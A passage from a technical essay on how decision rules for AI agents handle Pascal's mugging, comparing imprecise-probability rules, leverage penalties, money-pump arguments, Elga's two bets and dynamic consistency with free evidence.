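The lower probability can meet this condition either by being zero or by shrinking at least as fast as the promise grows, as it does under a leverage penalty. Suppose one function in the set gives a promise of V units a probability of 1/V. Under that function, the expected gain from any promise is 1 unit, so the worst value of paying is at most −4. The agent therefore refuses, even if the other functions give the promise much higher probabilities.

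The imprecise agent therefore needs a leverage penalty in only one of its functions, but it then has the penalty's weaknesses too. If that function gives the lowest probability in the set, the agent will again pay on evidence that favours the mugger by ten to one. Adding a function with a steeper penalty, such as 1/V², would make the agent behave like Yudkowsky's Muggle, who refuses even after the sky opens. Under gamma-maximin, the agent always judges a promise by the lowest probability in the set, however well the other functions have predicted the evidence.

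### What Pascal's wager shows about a lower probability of zero

Philosophers have discussed the zero option mainly in discussing Pascal's wager, where the prize is infinite. Hájek argued in 2000 that an agnostic whose probabilities for God's existence include 0 can escape the wager. Wagering for God has infinite expected utility under every positive probability, but at zero it is worth only as much as a religious life in a godless world, which may be less than a secular one. If it is less, the better choice depends on which probability is used, so rationality does not require the agnostic to wager.

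Duncan calls this position dogmatic, because no evidence can raise a zero probability under Bayes' rule. A booming voice from above, followed by a proof of Goldbach's conjecture written in the sky, would make Duncan believe in God, but the agnostic's lower probability would stay at 0. The agnostic would not pay even a penny for a bet worth $100 million if God exists. Neiva adds that if evidence narrowed the agnostic's range to a single value, that value could only be 0.

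If the agent's probabilities for the mugger's claim run from 0 to 10^-12 and it then sees evidence that favours the claim by 10^15 to 1, the upper probability rises to about 99.9%, but the lower one stays at 0. A Gamma-maximin agent therefore still refuses to give up 5 units.

*Pascal's Wager and Imprecise Probability* (Rinard 2018) concludes that the wager succeeds if the agent's range of probabilities excludes 0 and fails if the range includes 0. It also argues that a rational agent's range for a contingent claim never includes 0, and therefore that imprecision never helps a rational agent escape the wager. *Against Radical Credal Imprecision* (Rinard 2013) reports an argument by Miriam Schoenfield that also supports excluding 0. If one claim entails another but not the reverse, an agent with no evidence should be more confident of the weaker claim. For example, it should think the mugger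 more likely to deliver than to deliver and then sing a song. A probability function that assigns 0 to the mugger delivering must also assign 0 to him delivering and then singing, so it cannot represent this difference in confidence.

Neiva also thinks that a rational range excludes 0, and tests five decision rules on the wager. If the range excludes 0, all five require wagering over not wagering. If it includes 0, only the rule of choosing by the best case always requires it. Whether the other four do depends on how good religious and secular lives would be if there were no God.

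### Finite prizes are different

These results carry over only partly to a mugger, because excluding 0 has a much weaker effect when the prize is finite. Suppose an agent's set contains every probability above 0 and up to 10^-12. An infinite prize has infinite expected utility at every probability in the set, so the agent would accept Pascal's wager. But for any finite prize, the expected value of paying approaches −5 as the probability approaches 0, so a Gamma-maximin agent refuses.

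This agent avoids assigning zero, but it still cannot learn. Rinard describes an urn in which either all the marbles are green or only a tenth of them are. Suppose the agent's probabilities for the first hypothesis cover every value strictly between 0 and 1. After the agent draws four billion green marbles in a row, with replacement, the range is the same. Each probability in the set has risen, but others that started closer to 0 have taken its place. The lower limit of the mugging victim's probabilities would be stuck at 0 in the same way. Hájek and Jackson mention infinitesimal lower limits, which are positive but smaller than every ordinary positive number. An infinitesimal chance of any finite reward is still worth less than 5 units, but finite evidence cannot raise an infinitesimal to an ordinary probability.

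If the lower limit is an ordinary positive number, the agent can learn, but a large enough promise can make it pay. Hájek and Jackson argue similarly in defence of Pascal. Any actual audience is finite, so one member assigns the lowest positive probability to God's existence, and a large enough finite prize would persuade even that person. A mugger can persuade agents in the same way if their lower probabilities don't depend on his promise.

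An agent can easily acquire such a limit by comparing the promise with a known chance. Suppose it judges that the mugger is more likely to keep his promise than a fair coin is to land heads 60 times in a row. Every function in its set must then give the promise a probability above 2^-60, or about 8.7 × 10^-19, so the agent pays if the mugger promises 6 × 10^18 units. To keep refusing as the promises grow, it would have to compare them with longer runs of heads, adding about ten tosses for every thousandfold increase, which is a leverage penalty again.

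A different way of learning would avoid some of these problems. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions proposals to drop functions that gave the evidence an extremely low probability. The relative-likelihood method in *Credal Machine Learning for Risk-Averse Decision Making* has a similar effect if the agent rebuilds its set from all its data. Suppose α is 0.05 and the agent has seen 1,000 muggers break their promises. The set then includes rates of honest muggers from 0, which fits the data best, to about 0.3%. The lower probability is 0, so a Gamma-maximin agent refuses. But if the next mugger keeps his promise, 0 no longer fits the data and drops out of the set.

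The lower probability then jumps to about 2 in 100,000, and the agent will pay 5 units for any promise above roughly 270,000. A mugger can exploit this by keeping one small promise and then making an enormous one. To prevent this, the designer would have to make the agent treat large promises as less credible than small ones, regardless of how often small ones have been kept.

### Threats depend on the upper probability

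Suppose the mugger instead threatens to destroy 10^15 units unless the agent gives him 5, and paying is certain to prevent the harm. The agent's probabilities for the threat again range from 0 to 10^-12. Paying has an expected value of −5 under every probability function, while refusing has an expected value between −1,000 and 0. A Gamma-maximin agent now pays the 5 units to avoid the worst case of −1,000.

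Duncan derives the general condition for a version of Pascal's wager in which God punishes non-believers by a finite amount. Gamma-maximin permits non-belief only if the upper probability of God's existence is no greater than the loss from false belief divided by the loss from the punishment. If the punishment is 1,000 times as bad as a needlessly religious life, the upper probability can be at most 1/1,000. For the mugger's threat, the corresponding limit is 5 / 10^15, or 5 × 10^-15, and the agent's upper probability is 200 times that limit.

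A leverage penalty therefore protects against threats only if every function in the set gives larger threats proportionally lower probabilities. Adding functions to the set can make a Gamma-maximin agent give in, but never makes it more resistant. An expected-utility maximiser with a probability of 10^-15 would refuse this threat, but a Gamma-maximin agent whose probabilities run from 10^-15 to 10^-12 pays. The infra-Bayesian agents in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) also choose by lower expectations, so threats are a natural test for them too.

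Duncan cites three conditions from the philosopher John Rawls that make worst-case reasoning sensible. The probabilities must be unknown or very insecure, the worst outcome of the chosen option must be satisfactory, and the worst outcomes of the rejected options must be intolerable. The mugger's promise, which a Gamma-maximin agent refuses, fails the third condition because losing 5 units is tolerable. His threat, which the same agent pays to avoid, meets all three if losing 10^15 units would be intolerable. Rawls's conditions therefore support Gamma-maximin only in the case where the agent pays.

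The Hurwicz rule does no better. Refusing the threat is worth −1,000h, so the agent refuses it only if the weight h is at most 0.005, and it refuses the promise only if h is at least 0.995. With any weight in between, the agent pays in both cases. No weight makes it refuse both unless the upper probability times the stakes is at most 10 units, which is twice the cost.

### Keeping the status quo

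Maximality permits both paying and refusing when the mugger makes his threat, just as it does for his promise. The economist Truman Bewley suggested a way to decide such cases. Bewley, in *Knightian Decision Theory*, drops the completeness axiom, so that an agent may have no preference between two options without being indifferent. An inertia assumption then makes the agent keep the status quo unless it prefers an alternative. If it prefers an act only when that act is better under every function in its set, and the status quo is not paying, it refuses both the promise and the threat:

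| Offer | Range of probabilities | Gamma-maximin | Hurwicz (h = 0.5) | Maximality alone | Maximality with status quo |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Promise | 0 to 10^-12 | refuses | pays | permits both | refuses |
| Threat | 0 to 10^-12 | pays | pays | permits both | refuses |
| Promise | 10^-14 to 10^-12 | pays | pays | pays | pays |
| Threat | 10^-14 to 10^-12 | pays | pays | pays | pays |

If the agent treats the status quo as its default, it can resist both kinds of mugger as long as one function in its set gives the mugger's claim a low enough probability. The lower probability must still be zero or shrink as the stakes grow, as the last two rows show. But the agent no longer needs a leverage penalty in every function to resist threats.

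Whether the agent pays can depend on what counts as the status quo. Suppose it has a standing order that will send 5 units tomorrow to the mugger who made the promise, and cancelling is free. Paying is now the default. Under the function that gives the promise a probability of 10^-12, cancelling would lose 995 units of expected value, so the agent doesn't prefer to cancel and the payment goes through. A designer could avoid this by defining the status quo as keeping all resources, regardless of existing arrangements. But the agent would then also cancel standing orders that its owner wanted to keep if their benefits were equally uncertain.

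### If refusing might also bring the prize

So far the agent has assumed that only paying could bring the prize. But the opposite muggers in the previous section reward people who refuse. For an agent with a single probability function, the two possibilities cancel only if their probabilities match very closely.

A credal set can remove the need for such a close match. Let a be the probability that paying brings the prize and b the probability that refusing does. Suppose a ranges from 10^-14 to 10^-12, and the agent is so unsure how the two compare that b could be anything from a tenth of a to ten times a. Under a probability function with b = 10a, refusing is better however large the promised prize. Maximality rules out refusing only if paying is better under every function in the set, so an agent that uses maximality and defaults to the status quo refuses.

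Neither probability has to be zero or shrink as the promised reward grows, and the agent can still learn. Evidence that favours paying by two to one is too weak to change its choice, because refusing remains better under some functions. After evidence of twenty to one, a is at least twice as large as b under every function, and the agent pays for the example offer. This answers part of Yudkowsky's objection to cancellation, that the mugger's words would tip the balance slightly towards paying. A slight tip no longer persuades the agent, but evidence that outweighs its uncertainty about which probability is larger still can. Duncan suggests a similar reply to Pascal, that we may be completely ignorant of whether God, if he exists, treats believers better than non-believers.

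Gamma-maximin does not give the same protection, because it compares each option's worst case, even when those worst cases come from different probability functions. Paying is worth at least 10^-14 × 10^15 − 5 = 5 units, while refusing may be worth as little as 10^-15 × 10^15 = 1 unit. The Gamma-maximin agent therefore pays, although refusing has a much higher expected value under some functions in its set.

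The protection that maximality gives has a drawback, because an agent can be just as unsure about ordinary good deeds. Mogensen compares the Against Malaria Foundation, which distributes bed nets and saves a young child's life for about $4,500, with the Make-A-Wish Foundation, which spends about $7,500 on average to grant a sick child's wish. Saving a life seems clearly better, but its long-run effects are uncertain. Preventing deaths from malaria might make the population larger or smaller, either of which might be good or bad in the long run, and it might also slightly raise or lower the risk of human extinction.

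Mogensen cites Bostrom's estimate that reducing this risk by a billionth of a billionth of a percentage point is worth about 10^20 lives in expectation. At these stakes, tiny differences in probability outweigh the lives saved by bed nets. Mogensen argues that a reasonable credal set would include at least one function that favours Make-A-Wish, so maximality permits giving to either charity. The same uncertainty could lead an agent with a status-quo default to keep the money, since there might be no donation that is better than keeping it under every function. An agent that refuses muggers under such a rule may therefore also be prevented from doing much good.

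### Known odds

Imprecision gives no protection when the agent knows the odds. Rinard describes an urn with a million marbles, one white and the rest green. Every function in a rational agent's set gives drawing the white marble a probability of exactly one in a million, because the agent knows how many marbles there are. Likewise, if the agent knows that a lottery ticket has a 10^-12 chance of winning 10^15 units, the lower and upper probabilities are both 10^-12. The ticket is worth 1,000 units under every function, so the agent gives up 5 units for it under any of the four rules, as an expected-utility maximiser would.

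This is an advantage in cases like Kaczmarek's warlord, who will release the medicine if it snows in Los Angeles. Weather records could keep the lower probability of snow well above zero, while nothing comparable supports the stranger's claim to magical powers. A Gamma-maximin agent can therefore take the warlord's bet and refuse the stranger, even if both claims have the same upper probability. A threshold set on upper probabilities would treat the two cases alike.

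But when the odds are known, an agent with unbounded utility is as reckless with a set of probability functions as it was with a single one. In Beckstead and Thomas's example, a devil offers tickets with exact probabilities. Each swap raises the expected number of years, so the agent accepts all 50,000 swaps.

A mugger could use known odds to make a better offer. Suppose he shows the agent a prize of 10^15 units and charges 5 units for a bet that wins it if a fair coin lands heads 40 times in a row, which has a probability of about 9.1 × 10^-13. If the agent is sure he will hand over the prize, the expected gain is about 905 units after subtracting the 5-unit stake. If it thinks the probability that he will do so is between 1/2 and 1, the worst expected gain is still about 450 units, so even a Gamma-maximin agent accepts.

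## Which of these agents can be led into a sure loss by a series of offers?

Some agents that refuse the example offer will accept a series of trades that leaves them worse off whatever happens. An expected-utility maximiser that pays the mugger usually won't accept such a series.

### How a money pump works

*Money-Pump Arguments* (Gustafsson, 2022) defends the axioms of expected utility theory by showing how agents that violate them can be led into a sure loss. The simplest money pump exploits cyclic preferences, like those that state discounting produced in an earlier example, where the agent preferred bet A to bet B, B to C, and C to A.

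Suppose the agent starts with bet A. It swaps A for C, then C for B, and then pays $1 to swap B for A. It now has its original bet but one dollar less, and the trader can repeat the same offers.

The agent knows all the offers in advance, and the trader has no information that the agent lacks. The loss comes from the agent's preferences alone, so defenders of the axioms take a money pump as proof that those preferences are irrational. A designer's practical worry is that an adversary who knows an agent's preferences could take money from it.

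Whether the pump works depends on how the agent handles a series of choices. There are three main methods:

- Myopic choice: the agent compares only the options in front of it, as if no more offers would follow.
- Backward induction: the agent works out what it would do at the last offer, uses that to decide about the offer before, and so on back to the present.
- Resolute choice: the agent picks the best plan at the start and carries it out, even if it would later prefer to do something else.

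The agent above lost its dollar because it chose without considering later offers. If it used backward induction, it would foresee that it would pay $1 to swap B for A at the end, so swapping C for B would leave it with A and a dollar less. It prefers to keep C, so it would make only the first swap and pay nothing.

*Money Pump with Foresight* describes a pump that defeats backward induction, provided the trader is persistent. Gustafsson and Rabinowicz (2020), in *A Simpler, More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight*, raise a further difficulty. Backward induction assumes that the agent would go on trusting its future rationality even at points it could reach only by choosing irrationally. They argue that this worry doesn't arise if backward induction tells the agent, at every step, to make the choice that ends the series. The same three bets can make a pump of this kind. The agent holds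 A, and the trader makes up to three offers:

1. The agent can pay $1 to keep A and end the trading.
2. If it refuses, it can swap A for B and end the trading.
3. If it refuses again, it can swap A for C.

The agent would take C at the third offer. At the second it is choosing between B and C, so it would take B. At the first it is choosing between B and A minus a dollar, so it pays the dollar. It could have kept A for free by refusing all three offers.

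Resolute choice avoids exploitation, but Gustafsson rejects it. The usual objection is that when the time comes to carry out its plan, a resolute agent must either act against its preferences or change them, and changing them does not defend the original ones. This objection matters less for a machine, because a designer can program it to follow its plans, although some plans are not worth following.

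### The pump against thresholds

Kosonen concludes that the independence money pump is a difficult challenge for anyone who wants to ignore small probabilities. Suppose an agent that uses stochastic discounting with a threshold of 1% can choose between a sure 50 units and a gamble with a 10% chance of 1,000 units. The agent prefers the gamble because it is worth 100 units.

Now suppose the agent gets its choice only if an event with a probability of 5% occurs. The overall chance of winning 1,000 units is then 0.5%, which the agent ignores, so it values a 5% chance of the gamble at nothing. It values a 5% chance of 50 units at 2.5 and now prefers that option, reversing its earlier preference.

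A trader can exploit this when the agent holds a ticket that pays 50 units if the event occurs. The trader promises that the agent may swap the 50 units for the gamble if it wins them. Before anyone knows whether the event will occur, the trader offers to cancel the swap for a fee of 1 unit.

The agent knows by backward induction that it would make the swap, so it treats its ticket as a 5% chance of the gamble, which it values at zero. Paying 1 unit to cancel the swap would make the ticket worth 2.5 units, or 1.5 after the fee, so the agent pays. But it could have kept the ticket and declined the swap without paying, which would have left it 1 unit better off whatever happened.

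A myopic agent would not pay the fee, because it sees no reason to pay for a ticket it already holds. But a different series of offers can exploit it. If it starts with a ticket for the gamble, it pays 1 unit to swap this for the ticket for 50 units and, if the event occurs, pays another unit to swap back.

| Series of offers | Myopic choice | Backward induction | Resolute choice |
|---|---|---|---|
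| Holds ticket for 50; can pay 1 to cancel the later swap | pays nothing | pays 1 for what it could have had free | pays nothing |
| Holds ticket for the gamble; can pay 1 for the ticket for 50, then 1 to change back | pays 1, or 2 if the event occurs | pays nothing | pays 1 and keeps the ticket for 50 |

In the second series, the resolute agent pays for a ticket it could not have got for free, so its payment is not a sure loss.

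Lowering the threshold doesn't protect the agent. If the threshold is 10^-9, the trader can use a gamble with a 10^-8 chance of 10^10 units, which is again worth 100. A 5% chance of that gamble has only a 5 × 10^-10 chance of winning, which is below the threshold, so the agent pays as before.

The trader has to sell his cancellations one at a time. If he offered three at once, for three independent events, the chance of winning 1,000 units at least once would be about 1.5%, above the 1% threshold. The agent would value the three gambles at about 15 units and the three tickets for 50 at about 7, so it would want to keep the swaps.

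### When the plan involves a large loss

Resolute choice protects the agent from the first series but requires a modest sacrifice. If the event occurs, the agent takes 50 units instead of a gamble it now values at 100. The sacrifice can be ruinous when losses are involved.

Suppose that, if the 5% event occurs, the agent can accept a gamble with a 90% chance of winning 1 unit and a 10% chance of losing a million. When the agent makes its plan at the start, the overall chance of the loss is 0.5%, which it ignores, so it values accepting at 0.045 units and declining at zero. Once the event has occurred, the agent counts the 10% risk in full and values the gamble at about −100,000 units.

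An agent that uses backward induction knows it would decline the gamble, so it would pay a hundredth of a unit in advance to bind itself to accept. This is a money pump, because the agent could have accepted later without paying. A resolute agent avoids this payment by accepting the gamble when the time comes, despite a 10% risk of losing a million units.

This gets worse the earlier the agent makes its plan. If a danger arises only in situations whose combined probability was below the threshold when the agent was switched on, a resolute agent will ignore the danger even once it is in one of those situations.

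Kosonen also discusses a money pump for continuity. Suppose the agent values an exactly 1% chance of winning 1,000 units at 10 units. If there is also a one-in-a-trillion risk that the prize will not be paid, the overall chance falls just below its 1% threshold, so the agent values it at zero. It would pay 4 units to remove the risk, even if the risk were a billion times smaller. The payment has a tiny chance of saving the prize, so Gustafsson, like Bales, does not count this as a full money pump.

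### Elga's two bets

The best-known argument against imprecise credences concerns a gain that the agent fails to take. Elga (2010), in *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp*, describes two bets on a claim such as that it will rain tomorrow:

- Bet 1 loses $10 if it rains and wins $15 if it doesn't.
- Bet 2 wins $15 if it rains and loses $10 if it doesn't.

The agent knows that it will be offered Bet 1 and, immediately afterwards, Bet 2. It learns nothing about the weather in between, and it cares only about money, valuing every dollar equally. If it accepts both bets, it gains $5 whatever the weather.

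An agent with a single probability for rain always accepts at least one of the bets, since Bet 1 is favourable below 60% and Bet 2 above 40%. If an agent's probabilities instead range from 10% to 80%, the expected value of Bet 1 ranges from −$5 to $12.50, and that of Bet 2 from −$7.50 to $10. If this agent considers each bet separately, maximality and E-admissibility permit it to refuse both and miss a guaranteed $5. Elga finds this plainly irrational and concludes that perfectly rational agents have precise probabilities.

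Elga considers several ways to avoid this conclusion. The agent could bet as if its probability were 45%, the midpoint of its range. A ticket that pays $100 if it rains would then be worth exactly $45 to the agent, which is odd if its evidence is too thin to support an exact probability. Alternatively, refusing Bet 1 could narrow the agent's range to between 60% and 80%, so that it then accepts Bet 2. But by the same logic, putting on a rain poncho should make someone more confident that it will rain.

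The agent could also plan to accept Bet 2 if it refuses Bet 1. Elga objects by comparing Sally's situation after she has refused Bet 1 with one in which Bet 2 is the only bet she ever hears about. Her beliefs and the possible winnings are the same in both, and she cares only about money, so rationality cannot require her to accept Bet 2 in one and leave her free to refuse it in the other. Elga thinks a bare rule against breaking plans is no more plausible than a rule against breaking mirrors. The same objection applies to a rule that judges whole sequences of choices.

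This is a good objection to counting planning as part of perfect rationality, but a weaker one to building an agent that plans, because following the plan leaves Sally no worse off by her own standards and keeps her from missing the $5.

### Missing a gain and losing money

An agent that refuses both bets loses nothing. If it accepts both, whoever offered them loses $5, so offering the pair is not a way for an adversary to make money.

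But maximality also permits real losses. If an agent's probabilities for the example offer range from 0 to 10^-12, maximality allows it to swap 5 units for the promise and then swap the promise back for 4. An agent that chooses at random between permissible acts would make both swaps about a quarter of the time, losing one unit each time.

An agent that follows the status-quo rule from the previous section cannot be led into a sure loss by a series of swaps, as long as its credal set doesn't change. Each swap it makes raises expected utility under every function in the set, so the whole series does too. The agent would still turn down Elga's two bets if it considered them one at a time.

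### Can foresight rescue imprecise agents?

Elga originally thought that Gamma-maximin could also lead an agent to refuse both bets. It does if the agent is myopic, because each bet has a negative expected value in the worst case. Mahtani (2016), in *Imprecise Probabilities and Unstable Betting Behaviour*, works through what happens when it uses backward induction:

| Bet 1 | Worst expected value if it accepts Bet 2 | Worst expected value if it refuses Bet 2 | Choice on Bet 2 |
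|---|---|---|---|
| accepted | $5 | −$5 | accepts |
| refused | −$7.50 | $0 | refuses |

Before it decides about Bet 1, the agent can work out that accepting will lead to a sure $5 and refusing will lead to nothing, so it accepts both bets. In *Errata for Subjective probabilities should be sharp* (2012), Elga credits this point to Teddy Seidenfeld and concedes that Gamma-maximin escapes the argument, but adds that the rule sometimes makes an agent pay to avoid relevant information. Bradley and Steele, whom Mahtani cites, also defended imprecise agents by appealing to foresight.

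Chandler, in *Subjective Probabilities Need Not Be Sharp*, proves that a Gamma-maximin agent accepts at least one bet, whatever its range of probabilities for rain. If its lower probability of rain is above 40%, it would accept Bet 2 even after refusing Bet 1. If the lower probability is 40% or less, the worst expected value is at most zero for refusing Bet 1 and at least $5 for accepting it, so the agent accepts Bet 1. The proof assumes the agent is certain that it will choose rationally later, keep the same beliefs about rain and remember its first choice.

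Chandler shows that foresight alone doesn't stop an agent from refusing both bets under the more permissive rules, maximality and E-admissibility. Suppose one probability function in the agent's set gives rain a probability of 1 and another gives it 0, and the agent thinks it is equally likely to accept or refuse Bet 2. Under the first function, refusing Bet 1 is worth $7.50 on average and accepting it is worth −$2.50, so the agent may refuse. It may then refuse Bet 2 as well, because Bet 2 loses $10 under the second function.

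Sud (2013), in *A forward looking decision rule for imprecise credences*, adds a condition to E-admissibility. The agent should avoid any act that might lead to an inadmissible sequence of choices if another act rules this out. It therefore accepts Bet 1, because it then cannot end up refusing both bets, and remains free to accept or refuse Bet 2. The rule depends only on present and future choices, so it applies to Sally in the same way in both of her situations. Sud proves that it works for any finite series of choices between two bets on a single claim.

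With three options at each step, it can fail. Sud imagines a game show in which Michael opens one of the first three doors and then one of the last three. His winnings depend on a claim whose probability, as far as he knows, could be anything from 0 to 1:

| Door | Winnings if the claim is true | Winnings if it is false |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $9 | $5 |
| 2 | $5 | $10 |
| 3 | $8 | $7 |
| 4 | $4 | −$4 |
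| 5 | −$4 | $4 |
| 6 | $2 | $2 |

Each of the last three doors is best at some probability, so Michael may choose any of them. If he opens Door 1 and then Door 5, he wins $5 or $9, less than the $7 or $12 from Doors 2 and 6. Doors 2 and 4 pay $9 or $6, less than the $11 or $7 from Doors 1 and 6. Doors 3 and 5 pay $4 or $11, again less than Doors 2 and 6. Whichever door he opens first, he might then complete a sequence that is certainly worse than another.

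Grilo (2026) endorsed Elga's conclusion in a July 2026 forum post that shares the title of Elga's paper, *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp*. Michael St Jules replied, with reasoning similar to Sud's, that the agent should accept Bet 1. Accepting it rules out the sequence in which the agent refuses both bets. In some cases accepting is therefore better than refusing, whatever the weather, and in all other cases the two options are incomparable.

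Grilo replied, in an answer drafted by the AI model Claude, that accepting Bet 1 is certain to turn out better only if the agent would accept Bet 2 after accepting Bet 1 but refuse it after refusing Bet 1, which treats Sally's two identical choices differently. But an agent that picks at random between permissible acts can choose differently in the two cases without following any rule that distinguishes them. If it picks with equal chances, this combination comes up a quarter of the time, and refusing Bet 1 is never certain to turn out better. St Jules's argument therefore works for such an agent.

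Mahtani objects to backward induction. Someone with an imprecise probability for rain might accept a bet that costs 50 cents and pays $1 if it rains, then refuse the same bet five minutes later. If people cannot predict their own choices, they cannot plan around them. This is a reasonable description of people, but a program that calculates worst-case expected utilities will give the same answer each time. The objection applies more easily to a machine that chooses at random.

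### A pump against Gamma-maximin

Gamma-maximin's success with Elga's bets does not make it safe in general. Elga and Gustafsson (2026) argue that, under general conditions, agents who are averse to ambiguity, as many people are in Ellsberg's problem, will give up something they could have kept for free and get nothing in return. Their argument does not assume that an agent expects to choose rationally after an irrational choice.

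A simpler pump, which does rely on backward induction, can make a Gamma-maximin agent lose money. The agent's probabilities for rain again range from 10% to 80%. It holds a ticket that pays $10 if a fair coin lands heads and it rains, or if the coin lands tails and it stays dry. Before the toss, the ticket's expected value is $5 under every probability function.

After the toss, the ticket's worst expected value is $1 if the coin landed heads and $2 if it landed tails. The agent would therefore sell it for $3 either way. Knowing this, it expects to end up with $3. If a trader offers to charge $1 to make the ticket impossible to sell, the agent accepts, because a ticket it has to keep is worth $4 after the fee. It could have kept the ticket for free by refusing to sell.

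The status-quo agent has no reason to pay. The ticket could be worth up to $8 after heads and up to $9 after tails, so under some functions keeping it is better than selling it for $3.

### Why expected-utility maximisers escape

An expected-utility maximiser ranks all its options by a single number. Each trade it makes leaves that number at least as high as before, so no finite series of trades can return it to its starting point with less money.

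It also avoids the independence pump. Making an option conditional on a 5% event multiplies its expected utility by 0.05, so the gamble worth 100 units and the sure 50 become worth 5 and 2.5. Their order stays the same, so the agent still wants the swap and won't pay to cancel it. The same reasoning applies when utility is bounded. With the function Bx/(B + |x|) and B at 10^6, the gamble and the sure 50 are worth about 99.9 and 50.0, and multiplying by 0.05 reduces these to about 5.0 and 2.5.

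An infinite series of trades, however, can lead an agent with unbounded utility into a sure loss. The agent accepts every swap that Beckstead and Thomas's devil offers. After any finite number of swaps it still has some chance of winning, but if the devil never stops, that chance shrinks towards zero and the agent never receives a prize, so it has given up a guaranteed year of life for nothing. The bounded agent in the earlier example soon stopped swapping.

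A bound on utility doesn't protect against every infinite series of offers. An agent could keep accepting ever smaller improvements to a prize that it receives only if it stops. A designer could prevent this by making the agent ignore improvements below some minimum. With utility between −10^6 and 10^6 and a minimum of 1 unit, the agent can make at most 2 million swaps. No such limit exists if utility is unbounded. One objection that Gustafsson lists, that money-pump arguments prove too much, also relies on infinite cases. If such a series can trap an agent that satisfies all the axioms, being trapped doesn't show that an agent is irrational.

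An unbounded agent can also lose money in just two offers if they involve St. Petersburg games. Suppose it holds a ticket for one. Like Lin in Russell and Isaacs's example, it values an unplayed ticket above any prize, so it would give up whatever its own ticket wins, plus another $100, for a fresh one. It knows this before the toss, so it would pay $50 to make the first ticket impossible to exchange, which gives it the same lottery for $50 instead of $100. It ends up $50 worse off than if it had declined both offers and kept the ticket.

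St Jules uses money pumps of this kind against Elga, arguing that if agents with precise probabilities and unbounded utilities need to bind themselves to avoid a loss, it is unfair to forbid imprecise agents from doing the same. Grilo replies that no evidence could support a lottery with infinite expected value over one with finite expected value, and so rejects infinite lotteries. According to St Jules, an agent that admits no upper limit to its impact cannot be certain that such lotteries are impossible, and even a tiny probability of one makes the total expected value infinite. Grilo thinks this would leave every quantity with an infinite or undefined expected value. De Blanc's theorems imply much the same for agents like AIXI with unbounded utilities.

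### Muggers who come back

An agent can be immune to every finite money pump and still give away everything it has. In Kosonen's dialogue "Pascal's Hell", Satan offers to toss a heavily biased coin. If it lands heads, he will create a thousand googolplex happy planets. If it lands tails, everyone on Earth will suffer excruciating pain for fifty years, and then he will return with the same offer. The chance of at least one head in 20 million tosses is one in a googolplex.

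Pascal, whose utility is unbounded, accepts. Satan then admits that he misread the odds, which are far worse, and promises even more planets to make up for it, and Pascal accepts again. The coin could still land heads, but Pascal will almost certainly suffer a billion years of pain. Kosonen notes that a bounded agent would make the same choice if its bounds were far enough apart.

A leverage penalty stops Satan from improving his offer by adding planets, but anyone who can show the agent some evidence can still exploit it. The conjuror in the section on leverage penalties could get almost 50 units from an agent with k = 1. Suppose he returns every week with another promise of the same size, each to be kept in another universe, where the agent cannot check.

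If the agent judges each promise separately, it pays almost 50 units every week. An agent that starts with 1,000 units would have almost nothing left after 20 weeks.

The agent can protect itself by applying the penalty to the total of all the mugger's promises. The claim that he will keep n promises is then n times less probable than the claim that he will keep one, so the nth promise is worth only 50/n units. He can ask for almost 50 units the first time, 25 the second and 17 the third. The total still has no upper limit, but it grows so slowly that he would need about 270 million visits, or 5 million years, to collect 1,000 units.

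Yudkowsky's combination of the leverage penalty with a simplicity prior does better. Before any evidence, it limits the total expected gain from all possible promises to 1 unit. Evidence of 50 to 1 can raise this total to at most 50 units, so the conjuror cannot collect more than that, however often he returns.

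## Does the agent keep to its plans when it learns something new?

A dynamically consistent agent can act differently once it has new evidence. An agent that refuses a mugger today and pays him after he performs a miracle has kept to its plan if it intended all along to pay in that case.

### Free evidence

An expected-utility maximiser that updates by Bayes' rule keeps to its plans. The statistician I. J. Good proved in 1967 that such an agent also never gives up expected utility to avoid free evidence. Evidence is free in Good's sense if learning it changes neither the options nor the utilities of their outcomes. Learning who did it before reading a detective novel isn't free in this sense, because it lowers the utility of reading the book.

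Bradley and Steele (2016), in *Can free evidence be bad?*, illustrate the theorem with two urns, one full of black marbles and the other full of white ones. Someone tosses a fair coin to choose an urn, then draws a marble from it. The agent can take a bet that wins 3 units on black and loses 1 on white. If it doesn't know which urn was chosen, it bets and expects to gain 0.5 × 3 − 0.5 × 1 = 1 unit. If it finds out before betting, it bets only when the urn is the black one, and expects to gain 0.5 × 3 = 1.5 units.

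For the general proof, write V(a, E) for the expected utility of act a given evidence E. Then

Σ p(E) × max V(a, E) ≥ max Σ p(E) × V(a, E)

The agent picks the best act for each piece of evidence on the left side, and one act for all of them on the right. The left side cannot be smaller, because an agent that chooses separately could pick the same act every time.

This argument doesn't depend on the shape of the utility function, so it also applies to bounded agents. For example, the agent with utility function Bx/(B + |x|) and B = 10^6 refuses the example offer. Suppose the mugger may perform a feat that is certain if he is honest and has a 10^-8 chance if he is lying. Paying only after the feat adds about 10^-12 × 10^6 = 10^-6 to expected utility and subtracts about 5 × 10^-8, so the agent plans to do that. Once it has seen the feat, the probability that he is honest is about 10^-4 and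 the promise is worth about 100, so the agent pays as planned.

An agent with a leverage penalty also keeps to its plans, provided the penalty is only in the prior and the agent updates by Bayes' rule. It may abandon them if it applies the penalty again after each observation. Let k be 1, so that a prize of 10^15 units has a prior probability of 10^-15. Suppose the mugger is certain to give a sign if he is honest and has a 10% chance of giving it if he is lying. Paying 5 units only after the sign has an expected value of 10^-15 × 10^15 − 0.1 × 5 = 0.5 units, so the agent plans to do it. The sign raises the probability of the prize to about 10^-14. If the agent then reapplies the penalty and lowers the probability to 10^-15, it refuses to pay. An agent that foresaw this would pay up to 0.5 units in advance to bind itself to the original plan.

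An agent that follows Yudkowsky's proposal to revise his prior only once he sees a hole in the sky also abandons its earlier plan. Under the Muggle's original prior, the best plan was to refuse the mugger even after seeing the hole.

Good's argument can also fail for agents with unbounded utility, because it requires finite expected values. For example, Lin would rather not learn what her St. Petersburg ticket has won while she can still swap it for a new one.

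### Dilation

Credal sets cause a different problem. Suppose the agent knows nothing about a claim X, so its probabilities for X range from 0 to 1. Someone tosses a fair coin that has no connection with X. The agent then learns whether the statement "the coin landed heads if and only if X is true" is correct.

The philosopher Roger White suggested a way this could happen, in a puzzle described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Someone who knows whether X is true takes the statements "X" and "not X" and writes the true one on the heads side of a coin and the false one on the tails side. He paints over the coin so that nobody can tell which side is heads, then tosses it. The agent sees the coin land with "X" facing up, so X is true.

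For each function p in the set,

p(heads, given that the statement is correct) = p(X)

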